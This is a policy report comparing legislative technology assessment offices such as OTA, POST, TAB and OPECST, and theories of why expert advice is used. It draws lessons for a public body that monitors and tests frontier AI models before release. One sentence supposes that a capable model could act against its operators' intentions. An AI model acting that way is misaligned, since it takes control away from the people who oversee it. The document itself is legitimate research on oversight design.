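# What makes technology assessment institutions influential, and what an AI monitoring body can learn from them

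## What technology assessment offices do and what counts as influence

Technology assessment is the structured study of a technology's likely effects to inform public decisions about it. An assessment office does these studies for a legislature, either as part of it or from outside, on subjects ranging from nuclear fusion to the twice-yearly clock change. In 1976, Joe Coates formally defined the field as a class of policy studies on what may happen to society when a technology is introduced, extended or modified, with an emphasis on effects that are "unintended, indirect, or delayed". A study of the private car, for example, would focus more on suburbs and smog than on travel times. The International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA) still cites Coates's definition. Practitioners at first relied on forecasting, impact assessment and policy studies. Some later turned to methods meant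 to shape a technology while engineers were still developing it (van den Ende, Mulder and colleagues, 1998, *Traditional and modern Technology Assessment*).

### Why legislatures wanted advisers of their own

The term "technology assessment" came out of the US Congress in the mid-1960s, and the first office followed in 1972. One motive was the growing awareness that technical progress did harm as well as good. The other was constitutional, as Grunwald (2026) explains in *Science Advice to Parliaments*, because Congress was falling behind the president and the departments, which had the money, the staff and the access to scientists. Hahn, Merz and Scherz (2015), in *Identity Shaping*, trace the early discussion to the late 1960s, when Congress and the executive were at odds over access to technical advice. In *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972*, Congress found that the federal agencies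 "are not designed to provide the legislative branch with adequate and timely information", and that its own arrangements were no better. The Act created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which worked until Congress closed it in 1995.

European parliaments had the same complaint. In the early 1980s French legislators debated the government's nuclear, space and cable programmes and concluded that they could not assess them. According to the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* from EPTA, the network of European offices, they voted unanimously in 1983 to set up their own office. The Dutch education ministry founded one in 1986, and the European Parliament began an 18-month trial in 1987. The German Bundestag started debating the idea in 1973 but did not open its office, TAB, until 1990. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) spent its first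 three years outside Parliament as a charity, supported by learned societies and foundations, before both Houses took over its funding in 1992. EPTA now has thirteen full members and twelve associates, including Japan, South Korea, Chile and Mexico as associates.

### From request to report

An assessment normally begins with a question from politicians. At OTA, the process started with staff talking to committee members before any formal request arrived, according to OTA's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*. A committee chairman then made the request, usually together with the committee's senior member from the other party. Staff checked whether they had the resources, whether they could give a useful answer, and whether interest was broad and bipartisan. A congressional board with equal numbers from each party decided whether to go ahead.

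For each major study, OTA assembled a panel of experts and people with a stake in the outcome. The panel met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticise drafts, but OTA did not ask its members to agree. In *The Assessment Process*, OTA said it sought a wide diversity of views and kept responsibility for the conclusions to itself. Staff and contractors gathered evidence through surveys, site visits and workshops, and internal and outside reviewers read the draft. Once the board had authorised release, OTA sent the report to the committee that had requested it and a summary to every member of Congress, then made the report public. A full assessment took one to two years. OTA had a staff of about 200 and drew on nearly 5,000 outside panellists and workshop participants a year.

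The German office, TAB, works in a similar way but selects its topics more strictly. About every 18 months, the Bundestag's committees and party groups submit 40 to 50 topics, and TAB can take on around twelve. The research committee must agree on the list by consensus so that the majority cannot strike out the opposition's questions. TAB commissions expert reports from research institutions and combines them into one report, usually with alternative courses of action. The committee formally approves the report, but Grunwald stresses that it certifies only that TAB has done the job it took on. The political debate over what to do comes afterwards.

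Most offices give legislators policy options, meaning a set of possible actions and their consequences, without recommending one. OTA arrived at this format partly by accident. Its first report, on generic drugs in 1974, included explicit recommendations. Hahn and colleagues attribute the end of that practice to the rule requiring approval by a majority of the bipartisan board.

### Advising a legislature and advising a government

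This reticence suits a parliamentary audience. A scientific adviser in government serves ministers who share a programme and want to deliver it, so the adviser can say which of two schemes will work better, and colleagues expect this. An adviser to Parliament writes for members of all political views, who may use the same page to attack or defend the same bill. In 2017 Britain had about 120 ministers, supported by a little over 400,000 civil servants, while Parliament had 650 elected members, more than 800 lords and a few thousand staff.

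Legislatures also do different work from ministries. Ministries make policy, while most legislators spend their time debating it, amending it and questioning the people who made it. A committee preparing to question a minister may therefore find a good question more useful than a finished answer.

Government advisers also have less freedom to speak publicly. In 2009 the British Home Office asked David Nutt to resign as chair of its advisory council on drugs after he wrote that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than many illegal drugs, which contradicted government policy. Parliamentary offices seem to face less risk of this, and some, including the Swiss office, deliberately use public debate to reach legislators.

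### Three kinds of influence

Leonhard Hennen and colleagues defined the impact of technology assessment as a change, brought about by the advice, in what the relevant people know, think or do. Their definition comes from a project on European technology assessment, published by the Europäische Akademie (2004), a German research institute. They distinguished impact from two looser notions, success and resonance. An office can succeed by satisfying its clients, or simply by surviving, without altering the course of any decision. A report can find resonance, such as a mention in a newspaper or a debate, and also alter nothing. Judging influence therefore always involves comparing what happened with what would have happened without the advice, which nobody can observe.

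Hennen and colleagues combined these three kinds of change with three sides of an issue to get nine types of impact. They placed 21 more specific roles within these types, drawing on their own experience and case studies.

| | Raising knowledge | Forming opinions | Initiating action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The technology** | Legislators learn the technical options and their consequences | The issue reaches the political agenda or the public | Policymakers order more research or set a new direction |
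| **The society around it** | Legislators see who is in conflict and why | Opponents rethink their positions or begin to trust one another | Governments bring new groups into the decision |
| **The policy** | Legislators see what existing and possible policies would do | Debate takes in more options and more points of view | Policymakers drop an option, back an innovation or pass a law |

In 2002, the Danish Board of Technology studied what would happen if the public sector switched entirely to open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change. Its expert group built an economic model and estimated savings of 4 to 6 billion kroner a year after a ten-year transition. The Europäische Akademie volume lists the study under raising knowledge, the first column, because it made a technical option visible. The same entry also credits the study with a revision of the government's IT strategy,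 which belongs in the third column, so a single study can count more than once.

Influence on how opinions form is harder to observe. Grunwald sees TAB's main use in helping parties work out where they stand on a new technology. Its reports on food waste and on data mining served as source material for debates in the full Bundestag, but that doesn't establish whether they changed any member's view.

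The clearest German case of initiating action concerns nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules. After TAB's study, the Bundestag called on the federal government in 2003 to promote research into the possible toxic effects of nanomaterials. The case is clear because both the report and the decision can be identified, and a link between them is plausible. Grunwald says such direct use is occasional and that most of the office's more than 200 reports have worked indirectly.

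Offices achieve some of the kinds of influence in the columns more often than others, but the kinds don't happen in a fixed order. Members, experts and interest groups who argue over how to frame a study may change their minds before anyone starts writing it. An office can also put an issue on the agenda just by choosing to study it.

### Why attribution is hard

Nearly all these examples come from people with a stake in technology assessment. Grunwald heads TAB, and practitioners developed the 2004 scheme by reflecting on their own work. They may well be right about their cases, but an outsider would struggle to check, because legislators seldom name the studies behind a law, and a clause that matches an option in a report may have come from somewhere else.

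Technology assessments compete with other, well-funded advice. Hennen and colleagues call an assessment "only one voice in a concert". The same chapter puts the number of people lobbying in Brussels at around 10,000 and notes that most European policymakers get their information mainly from interest groups. Even in a celebrated case, an assessment's influence can be hard to isolate. Admirers of parliamentary science advice cite the British approval in 2015 of mitochondrial donation, a fertility treatment that uses genetic material from three people, but many sources of evidence, inside Parliament and outside, were competing for members' attention.

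The way offices get their topics also makes their influence harder to isolate, because they mostly study what politicians already want to know about. In the 1990s, for instance, most assessments of genetic engineering and biomedicine appeared while legislators were already discussing whether to allow the applications being assessed. If a law follows such a report, the political interest that led to the request may also have led to the law. Advice that arrives while a decision is being made probably has the best chance of being used, but its effect is also the hardest to separate from other influences on the decision.

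A study can affect a decision through a long chain of people. Grunwald credits a TAB study with a part in the European Parliament's 2019 vote to end the seasonal clock change, which still needed agreement among the member states. The study reached Brussels because German Christian Democrats passed it on through their European party group. The people involved at each stage had their own reasons to act, so the study could be given too much credit. An office's influence can also be underestimated. If a minister reads a draft and quietly drops a bad clause, there may be no record that the office did anything.

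### Whether decisions are the right test

Hennen had already argued in 2000 that assessment offices should not be judged by their effect on political decisions, because they were not designed to influence decisions directly. Their task is to prepare knowledge relevant to a decision and to bring in the views of groups that technology policy usually leaves out. On legitimacy, the 2004 chapter adds that offices have methods for research and for organising debate but not for intervening in a vote, and that politicians would resent an office that told them how to vote. OTA's founding law supports Hennen's view, since the US Congress wanted the office's information as "one factor in the legislative assessment" of the matters before it. An office that had to show it had influenced laws would also be tempted to campaign for them, and legislators on the losing side would stop trusting it.

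This is a good defence of an advisory office, but a poor one for a body that a government sets up to help govern a technology. Even for advisory offices, the Europäische Akademie volume asks whether technology assessment is worth its public funding and whether it improves policy at all. The question matters more for a body whose purpose is protection. If such a body finds a serious hazard and everyone concerned reads the finding, but the developers and regulators carry on exactly as before, the body has failed even though it has raised knowledge.

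An assessment body can count as influential even if decision-makers don't follow every report. They may consider a finding and reject it for good reasons, and a test that counted this as failure would reward mere deference. It seems fairer to look across many findings and ask how often they changed decisions. It is hard to establish what would have been decided without the findings, but whether they had an effect still matters.

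### Frontier AI and the limits of the model

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train these models on vast amounts of text and other data. A single model can then write software, answer medical questions or carry out long tasks with little supervision. Developers do not know in advance everything a model will be able to do. An AI monitoring body is a public body that measures these models' capabilities and risks and reports them to decision-makers.

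The older offices fit this work badly. OTA needed one to two years for a full assessment, whereas developers may change a model within weeks, so a report could describe a system that nobody uses any more. Access to evidence is also a difficulty. The US Congress's 1972 Act required federal agencies to give OTA information on request and let its board issue subpoenas, but forbade it to operate "any laboratories, pilot plants, or test facilities". That was workable when agencies, companies and universities already held most of the evidence. Frontier AI developers hold the models, the training records and the results of their own tests, and a subpoena cannot produce some of the important facts because they do not exist until somebody runs an experiment.

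Failures may also be severe. A capable model could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or could act against its operators' intentions. This sharpens an old problem that Hennen and colleagues discuss as the Collingridge dilemma: assessors can shape a technology early on, when they know little about it, but can change less as they learn more. For a frontier model, the time between the first opportunity to test it and its public release may be very short. In pre-deployment testing, an outside body tries to examine the model during that time, while the developer can still decide whether to release it.

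## Theories of why expert advice is used or ignored

Decision-makers often ignore sound advice, and scholars disagree about why. Some emphasize what users think of the advice, while others emphasize whom the adviser depends on or what politicians stand to gain from knowing more. David Collingridge emphasizes timing. These explanations suggest different designs for an AI monitoring body, so it matters which the evidence supports.

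### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Scientists who advise governments have traditionally worried most about credibility, which is how far users believe the advice is technically sound. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) argued that advice also needs salience and legitimacy. Salience is how far the advice answers a question decision-makers are facing at the time. Legitimacy is how far users believe the advisers worked fairly and considered differing interests. The paper drew on earlier research, workshops with practitioners and the group's own case studies of water management, climate forecasting, crop breeding and fisheries.

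Their argument starts with one scientist advising one official, where the main risk is that the scientist answers a question the official doesn't have. If a second scientist makes a conflicting recommendation, the official must decide whom to believe. If there is also a second official with different interests, the two officials may disagree about whether the scientists framed the problem fairly. Most real decisions involve many scientists and officials, so all these difficulties arise together.

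Users also judge the same advice differently. On the American Great Plains, where farmers pump water from a shared aquifer, state officials may trust the state geological survey's work because other scientists have reviewed it. Landowners may dismiss the same work because the geologists don't know the local conditions. People who cannot check the science themselves judge the advice by clues such as who took part and whether the organisation has been right before.

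Cash and colleagues claim that each quality has a threshold, and that advice falling below any one threshold will probably fail, however well it does on the other qualities. More peer review, for instance, should not help a report on a question nobody is asking. One of their examples is the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which the parties to the UN biodiversity convention largely ignored because it did not address the decisions they faced. But the thresholds vary between issues and over time, and Cash and colleagues do not try to say where they lie. This makes the theory hard to refute, since one can always find some quality that a neglected report lacked. A fair test would rate advice on all three qualities before the decision and then see which advice decision-makers used.

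Efforts to increase credibility, salience or legitimacy often reduce one of the others. Conventional crop breeders, for example, kept farmers out of their experiments because they feared they could not standardise field trials with farmers involved. Their results stayed credible to other scientists but lost salience, because the new crops did not suit local growing conditions and farmers disliked how they tasted and stored. The work also lost legitimacy because farmers had no say in it. An international maize and wheat centre later began testing different ways to divide the stages of breeding between farmers and scientists. Giving farmers more of the work should make the crops more useful but the trials less uniform. The experiment was too recent for Cash and colleagues to report how well this worked.

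Closeness to decision-makers also has drawbacks. In Atlantic Canada, the scientific committee that estimated fish stocks had close ties to the fisheries department, and inshore fishermen thought it was politicised. The committee used catch rates from the offshore fleet but had no way to include the falling catches that inshore fishermen were seeing. The northern cod stock then collapsed. The inshore fishermen had complained mainly of unfairness, but they also had evidence that the scientists lacked.

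A fairer process can sometimes also be more accurate. In southwest Nebraska, farmers and state managers choose the questions for a computer model of the aquifer, such as what a cap on pumping would do. Federal scientists build the model and submit it to peer review. The local manager who brokers the work is accountable to a locally elected board and bound by state rules. A later paper by the same group, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), suggests that science is more likely to affect action when institutions raise all three qualities together. It also warns that "most efforts to enhance one succeed at the expense of the others", as Erica Goldman quotes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026). An office therefore has to be designed to improve all three. If the theory is right, the offices that politicians use most should be those that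 let them choose the questions but not influence the answers.

Goldman argues that OTA earned credibility and legitimacy but never salience. Yet committee chairmen had asked for its studies, so the studies must have been salient at least to them. Whether OTA achieved salience depends largely on which users one counts.

### Neutrality as a way to survive

Bimber's *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) challenged the prevailing view of how experts become politicised. It linked their behaviour to the structure of the institution they serve. Advisers depend on their clients for money and access. Wolf's *Neutral and Responsive Competence* summarises the political scientist Terry Moe's theory that the demands of the modern presidency push presidents to seek responsiveness over neutral expertise. An adviser with a single political client can therefore gain by moving towards that client's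 view.

An office that serves many committees, by contrast, has an incentive to keep its own preferences out of its reports, even if its staff have strong opinions. A report that pleases one committee chair may anger another, or the party that takes control after the next election, and any of them may later vote on the office's budget. Bimber calls this a "strategy of neutrality" and tests the idea on OTA's history, with comparisons to the other agencies that supported Congress. On this view, OTA's habit of offering policy options without choosing among them seems to be as much self-protection as modesty.

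The argument holds only if the clients disagree with one another and more than one of them can hurt the office. A governing board with equal numbers from each party offers little protection if one party always controls the money. Each side must also expect to lose power at some point, or the majority has no reason to want an adviser whom the opposition trusts. Finally, the clients must be able to notice a slant, which is difficult when it lies in a technical assumption that few legislators will check.

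An advisory office also needs supporters who value its advice enough to defend the office. Neutrality doesn't create these supporters, although it gives politicians fewer reasons to attack. *The Death of an Agency* (Bimber, 1998) found that Congress singled out OTA for closure because it had a tiny budget, low political visibility and no constituency. The interviewee in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* similarly said that a key vulnerability was that OTA's support came mostly from the committees rather than ordinary members.

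If Bimber is right, an office's reports should lean further towards its clients as the number of rival clients falls. His argument would be weaker if advisers with a single client contradicted that client as often as congressional offices contradict their committees. Any such comparison would have to include advisers who lost their posts, since those who remain may look agreeable partly because ministers have removed the others. David Nutt, for example, contradicted the British government over drugs, and the Home Office asked him to go. An AI monitoring body inside a single ministry would have no rival clients, so by Bimber's argument it would need some other protection for its findings.

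### What legislators stand to gain

Neutrality is of little use to an office if legislators don't want advice. *Shaping the impact* (Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez, 2003) begins with a point from organisation theory, that organisations gather far more information than they use in making decisions. Some of that information is valuable because it helps justify a decision, since a politician can point to evidence that did not come from a lobby. A legislator may therefore value a report without learning anything from it.

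How much legislators want independent information depends on their power over the executive. The US Congress is separate from the presidency and its committees have real influence over legislation, so knowledge gives members leverage. In most European parliaments, the majority keeps the government in office, the government drafts most bills, and party leaders enforce discipline. A member whose re-election depends on the party has little to gain from an assessment that embarrasses its ministers. Members who see their job as scrutinising the government have more use for such an assessment. European technology assessment offices therefore began as modest experiments that governments tolerated, except in Denmark, where an opposition majority forced a minority government to accept an office.

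Even then, someone has to push for an office at the right moment. Senator Edward Bartlett proposed a congressional science office in 1963, according to a history that OTA published, but his bill never reached the floor. A Spanish proposal in 1989 failed when an early election intervened and its backers changed. Because success depends on such luck, the theory is less able to predict where offices will appear.

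The theory explains more about what an office can do once it exists. Some offices, including the German and British ones, work mainly or only for parliament. Legislators influence the choice and timing of their studies and come to see the results as their own. Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez call this "owner identity" and think it brings an office trust and access. It also limits the office, because members may regard a campaign outside parliament as disloyal. The Danish, Dutch and Swiss offices also had to encourage public debate. They could win allies in the press, industry and citizens' groups, though legislators felt less ownership of their work. An in-house office should therefore affect laws most where power is spread among committees, while outside allies should matter more where ministers and party leaders decide.

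Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez tested these ideas with questionnaires and interviews among the people who ran the European offices. The offices had done more to raise knowledge than to initiate action, and closer ties to parliament did not seem to guarantee more effect on legislation. The clearest examples of action were Danish. A report on food and genes started a political debate that led to a law on genetically modified food, although the Danish interviewees admitted they could not isolate the report's effect. The pattern fits the theory, but the evidence comes from people at a handful of offices describing their own work. Denmark also differs from the other countries in ways unrelated to its office, so the comparison is only suggestive.

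An office may therefore survive by giving up influence. If it only supplies documents, it is fairly safe but may have only a marginal effect. It may change more by campaigning alongside the majority, until a new majority retaliates. Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez found that older offices had more effect on what legislators know, but an office's survival alone doesn't show that it changes policy.

Van Est, Nentwich and colleagues (2016) argue in *Seeing Technology Assessment with New Eyes* that offices depend on government, science and civil society as well as parliament, and that founders should accept this dependence if they want independent advice to have an effect. ARC-FUND, a Bulgarian organisation that wanted to start technology assessment there, considered the government a better client than parliament because the government largely steered decisions, while politicians preoccupied with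 the next election had little interest in complex, long-term questions. But closeness to power did not guarantee trust. When a temporary committee of the Bulgarian parliament held three hearings on shale gas in 2012, critics doubted its impartiality even though scientists and campaign groups were among the guests.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Expert advice may come at the wrong time even when officials are willing to listen. Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, a government can change its course easily, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology is hard to change because firms have built factories, people have formed habits and other products have come to depend on it. One of his examples was lead in petrol. Refiners and engine makers had adapted to leaded fuel, so removing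 the lead meant changing much else.

The dilemma arises because widespread use reveals a technology's harms but also makes the technology harder to change. Waiting for better evidence therefore reduces control over it, while acting early requires guessing about its harms.

Early warnings are particularly difficult for advisers. Cash and colleagues argue that advice lacks salience if it comes too early or too late. An early warning also rests on weak evidence, and its readers may have no decision to make. Under its founding Act, OTA was to provide "early indications" of what technologies would do, but it depended on requests from committees, which tended to ask about matters already before them.

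If Collingridge is right, early assessments, if believed, should change a technology's design more easily than late ones, which should mostly produce small adjustments. A run of late assessments that easily brought about large changes would be evidence against his view. Late change can still happen, as when governments eventually removed lead from petrol, but his dilemma implies that it is difficult.

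The dilemma is also less severe for some technologies than for others. Experiments can reveal certain harms before widespread use, and engineers can make some products easy to withdraw. Collingridge trusted keeping decisions easy to correct more than he trusted forecasting. Pre-deployment testing of frontier AI is meant to reveal harms earlier, but it may miss those that appear only when many people use the model. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can recall the copies.

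### Where the predictions conflict

The theories disagree most about publicity. Bimber's argument implies that an office should avoid taking sides in public, because every position makes an enemy. Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez expect an office under a strong executive to need outside allies, and it can hardly win them without publicity. An office could publicise its findings without recommending a response, but on a divisive issue the findings alone may look partisan.

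The effect of recommendations depends largely on whether the client is a single minister or a legislature of rival parties. Some predictions in the table below do not appear in the original works but follow from their arguments.

| Theory | Closeness to politicians | Giving recommendations | Speed | Public visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Salience, credibility and legitimacy** | Helps if politicians shape the questions but not the findings | Can make advice more useful, but can make it look biased | Advice must arrive when the decision does | An open process helps; publicity in itself may not |
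| **Bimber's neutrality argument** | Safe with many rival clients; causes drift with one | Dangerous with rival clients; expected with one | No clear prediction | Public positions make enemies, but obscurity leaves few defenders |
| **Institutional incentives** | Brings access and trust, but limits initiative | Risky if the majority changes | Access at the right moment is a major advantage | Helps most where the executive dominates |
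| **Collingridge's dilemma** | No clear prediction | Early advice should favour steps that are easy to reverse | Early advice preserves control but has weaker evidence | No clear prediction |
| **Conflict** | Yes: closeness brings access but can cost neutrality and legitimacy | Yes: useful direction against safety from political attack | Yes: waiting for the decision against acting before the technology is entrenched | Yes: avoiding enemies against winning allies |

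## How the offices compare in independence, money and form of advice

Parliaments differ in how much control they keep over their technology assessment offices. In France, members of parliament investigate the questions and write the reports. In Switzerland, a committee of experts chooses the topics and outside researchers do most of the studies. Other offices fall between these two, but they do not fit on a single scale of independence, because a parliament can control any of an office's questions, staff, money or conclusions without controlling the rest.

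### Politicians as authors

France's Parliamentary Office for the Evaluation of Scientific and Technological Choices (OPECST) has 18 members from the National Assembly and 18 from the Senate, with places shared among the parties according to their strength. The chair alternates between the two houses every three years. A council of 24 experts from different disciplines advises the members, but only a member can be a rapporteur, the person who investigates a question and writes the report.

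A study begins when a committee or the leadership of either house refers a question. The head of a party group, 60 deputies or 40 senators can prompt the leadership to do so, which lets the opposition request studies. The rapporteur first checks whether a useful study is feasible. This check rarely stops a study but can change its scope. EPTA's comparative table gives the example of a biofuels study that grew to cover non-food farm products in general. The rapporteur then holds hearings, visits sites and firms, and may hire outside experts. A parliamentary civil servant helps throughout. The full office decides whether to publish, usually unanimously.

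OPECST's rapporteurs have unusually strong powers for advisers. They can investigate any state agency directly and see any available document, except on military matters or state security. If someone obstructs them, they can ask for the powers of a parliamentary committee of inquiry. The exceptions would matter a lot for frontier AI, since a government might well treat tests of whether a model can assist cyberattacks as a security matter.

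The reports may include recommendations, which the rapporteurs word so that colleagues can use them directly in bills and budget debates. The rapporteurs are also party politicians, which is the arrangement's obvious weakness. Pairing a deputy with a senator and aiming for unanimity presumably limits partisanship, although unanimity can also soften an unwelcome finding.

Politicians do not necessarily work quickly either. In September 2025, the chair of the Assembly's economic affairs committee requested a study of the risks of acetamiprid, an insecticide. OPECST examined the draft note about seven months later, on 30 April 2026 (OPECST, 2026). The same committee had also requested the study of France's changing energy mix that a deputy and a senator presented in November 2025 (OPECST, *Compte rendu n° 216*, 2025).

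OPECST also returns to old subjects. It has examined the safety of nuclear installations repeatedly, and its *Rapport d'information* (2026) evaluates how France's 2021 bioethics law works in practice. An office that only answers new questions would seldom learn whether anyone had acted on its earlier advice.

### Short briefings from inside Parliament

Britain's POST also sits inside the legislature, but impartial officials and the doctoral students they supervise write its briefings. It has 13 permanent staff and can produce roughly 30 major briefings a year, according to *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology* (Bennett, 2026). Bennett runs the office, so the paper is authoritative on how POST works but less so on how well it works.

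Eight of POST's 13 staff do research. About 30 doctoral students a year each spend 13 weeks at POST and do much of the research and drafting. Their time is equivalent to more than seven full-time staff, which nearly doubles the research staff, and outside research bodies pay for them. POST and the national research funder, UKRI, also share a scheme that places eight academics in Parliament for three days a week, on subjects that include AI and national security.

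The staff have the most say in choosing topics. Members, the staff and POST's board all make suggestions, and other research teams in Parliament check them for duplication. POST then ranks the proposals by their use to members, their timeliness, what its own method would add, and whether the parliamentary libraries already cover the subject. The board meets quarterly to discuss the shortlist. It includes members of both houses, in line with the balance of parties, and experts nominated by the national academies. EPTA's older table lists the board as determining all of POST's activities, whereas POST's *What we do* describes it as advisory. That may be only a change of wording, but it fits Bennett's description of a process that officials run.

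The work follows a fixed timetable:

- Before the student arrives, POST publishes a call for contributions, which usually stays open for six to eight weeks.
- In weeks one to three, the student and a supervisor settle the scope and review the literature.
- In weeks two to five, the student interviews up to 15 people, including academics, companies, campaign groups and civil servants.
- By week eight there is a full draft, which two colleagues in Parliament check for impartiality and clarity.
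- By week ten the draft goes to outside reviewers, who have ten working days to comment.
- In week 13 the head of POST and a professional editor review the final text.

The briefing can run to 3,600 words plus a summary, and it contains no conclusions or recommendations from POST. It may end with a table of points for members to weigh when judging a policy. Outside reviewers include the government department or regulator responsible for the subject. They can correct mistakes about current policy, but their review also gives the executive an early look at material that members may use against it. POST limits the risk by asking reviewers to comment only on accuracy, impartiality and focus.

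POST can avoid making recommendations because other parliamentary bodies make them. Select committees, the cross-party groups that scrutinise government departments, use POST's briefings as evidence and then make recommendations to the government. Members and committee staff can also question POST in confidence about a recent briefing. It usually declines questions that go beyond that because its team is too small to maintain expertise in every field. Bennett says that demand for impartial research is hard to meet in time, and POST is trying out shorter reviews, written with academics, and AI tools that summarise interviews.

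### A research institute under contract

The German Bundestag keeps its office, TAB, outside its administration. Its rules of procedure allow the research committee to hire a scientific institution for the work. *Büro für Technikfolgen-Abschätzung beim Deutschen Bundestag* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2025) explains that the founders wanted administrative flexibility, access to existing expertise and less risk of party influence.

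Every five years the Bundestag invites bids for the contract. The same institute in Karlsruhe has won each time since 1990, sometimes with different partners. The contract requires scientific independence and ideological neutrality. It also protects TAB from its host, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Grunwald explains that the head of TAB takes no instructions from the university, so that it cannot use the office to lobby for itself. The contractor still has a reason not to annoy the committee that chooses the winner, because it has to bid again. The rule that the parties must agree reduces this danger, since pleasing the majority alone isn't enough.

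Politicians still closely control the programme. One member from each parliamentary group sits in a group of rapporteurs that usually meets monthly. Unlike the French rapporteurs, they don't write reports. They prepare the committee's decisions on topics, expert contracts and the acceptance of finished work, and they decide by consensus. The consensus rule protects the opposition's questions but, taken literally, also lets any party block a question it dislikes. It probably works because the parties bargain over a whole list of topics, so each has something to lose if they can't agree.

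The arrangement also ties TAB to the electoral calendar. After the 2025 election, the Bundestag formed a new research committee in May, but the rapporteurs did not resume their monthly meetings until September. They then had several finished reports to deal with, according to TAB (2026), and the office held no large events in the Bundestag that year. A body that has to warn about hazards could not wait for a committee to reassemble.

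TAB has been moving towards shorter work. Its early reports ran to several hundred pages. In 2024 and 2025 it completed eight full assessments and six compact studies, but the programme the committee approved in June 2026 has three full assessments and nine compact studies. TAB expects to carry these out in turn by the end of 2027. One covers the potential and risks of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. If that study comes late in the programme, members will have waited about 18 months for it.

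### Members who commission research

Members of the European Parliament supervise its technology assessment studies, which outside contractors carry out. When EPTA described the panel for Scientific and Technological Options Assessment (STOA), it had 24 voting members, appointed by eight parliamentary committees for renewable terms of two and a half years. A secretariat within the Parliament's research service runs the projects and hires universities, laboratories, consultancies or individual researchers. It has framework contracts with groups of experts, each covering a broad field for several years, so it does not have to start a new search for every question.

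Any committee or individual member can propose a study. The panel judges proposals by their relevance to Parliament's work, scientific interest, fit with the panel's priorities and the evidence already available. It may accept, change, merge or reject them. Since the panel's members come from the committees, each study has potential users from the start. The secretariat also takes results to the relevant committee before a project ends if the results are important or events have made the subject topical.

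Buying in research gives a small secretariat a wide range of expertise, but contractors take much of the knowledge with them when they leave. TAB faces the same risk and deals with it by having its own scientists combine the expert reports into one text. Losing the people who designed the last test would be a serious problem for a monitoring body that has to test successive AI models in a comparable way.

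### Offices that also address the public

The Dutch Rathenau Instituut has looser ties to politicians. It belongs to the Royal Academy of Sciences, and its own board selects the themes for a two-year programme. An advisory council with members from academia, business, politics and journalism helps identify the themes. The institute asks the lower house for its opinion, and the education minister comments on the programme before sending it to both houses.

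According to EPTA, the institute uses this freedom to choose themes involving technologies that society has not yet settled how to use, and it leaves room in its programme for current events. Its researchers use citizen panels and focus groups as well as interviews and statistics. They also appear at parliamentary hearings and write and speak in the national media.

Switzerland's TA-SWISS deliberately chooses controversial technologies. Its staff watch for new developments and draft proposals, and an executive committee of about 15 people from different professions decides which to take up. The office then invites bids from research groups. For each project, it forms a separate group of 10 to 20 specialists, who review the plan, the interim results and the final text. The studies may contain recommendations, and a short version of each goes to politicians and the public.

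TA-SWISS also runs discussion projects with citizens. It sends them a balanced brochure, holds the discussions and then publishes a report on what they supported or criticised and why. Legislators can use the report to learn what people would accept and which reasons they find persuasive, but they would need a technical study to learn whether a device is safe.

### Assessment within an audit agency

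After OTA closed, technology assessment in the US Congress moved to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO had about 3,000 staff when EPTA described it, and its science and engineering centre had 40 technical analysts in January 2012. The centre borrowed economists, statisticians and other specialists from the rest of the agency, and its own staff also worked on ordinary audits that raised technical questions.

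GAO gives first priority to work that Congress orders by law, then to requests from congressional leaders and from the chair or senior opposition member of a committee, and then to requests from individual members. Its head, the Comptroller General, can also start work on a significant emerging issue without being asked. It is rare for an office both to take requests from the opposition and to be able to start its own studies.

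A large agency can protect a small technical unit and give it access to staff and an established reputation, but the unit has to share both with the rest of the agency. GAO, for example, begins a requested assessment only if it has staff available and the topic is distinct enough from work already in progress.

### The offices side by side

The table adds OTA for comparison. Entries dated 2017 or earlier come from EPTA's comparative table. The network last revised that table in January 2017, and some of its figures are from 2012. A dash marks a missing figure.

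| Office | Who appoints or houses it | Who picks topics | Annual budget or who pays | Staff | Time to a report | Form of advice | Public participation | Access to evidence, including confidential information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OPECST** (France) | Both houses, by party strength | House leaders or a committee | Parliament | 36 members, helped by civil servants | About 7 months for one recent note | Recommendations allowed | Hearings, some open to the press | State documents, except military and security |
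| **POST** (UK) | Parliament employs the staff | Staff, advised by a board | Parliament; about £500,000 in direct costs (2017 or earlier) | 13 permanent (2026) | 3–6 months | Evidence without recommendations | Open call for contributions | Published research and interviews |
| **TAB** (Germany) | Karlsruhe institute, after consulting the committee | Research committee, by consensus | Bundestag, under a five-year contract | 8 scientists (2017 or earlier) | Programme of about 18 months | Options | Workshops, often with interest groups | Commissioned expert reports and workshops |
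| **STOA** (European Parliament) | Committees appoint the panel | The panel | European Parliament | Secretariat and contractors | – | Options | Panel meetings streamed online | Contractors' research |
| **Rathenau Instituut** (Netherlands) | Royal Academy of Sciences | Its own board | Public funds | – | Two-year programme | Findings for politicians and the public | Citizen panels and debates | Its own research and interviews |
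| **TA-SWISS** (Switzerland) | Executive committee of about 15 | The same committee | State funds and outside grants | 5 full-time posts (2012) | – | Recommendations allowed | Citizen discussions | Commissioned research |
| **GAO's science unit** (US) | Congress's audit agency | Congress or the agency's head | GAO | 40 analysts (2012) | – | Options; audits add recommendations | – | Federal records, through audits |
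| **OTA** (US, 1972–1995) | Congressional board with equal party numbers | Committees asked; the board decided | Congress | About 200 | 1–2 years | Options | Interest groups on study panels | Agency information and subpoenas |

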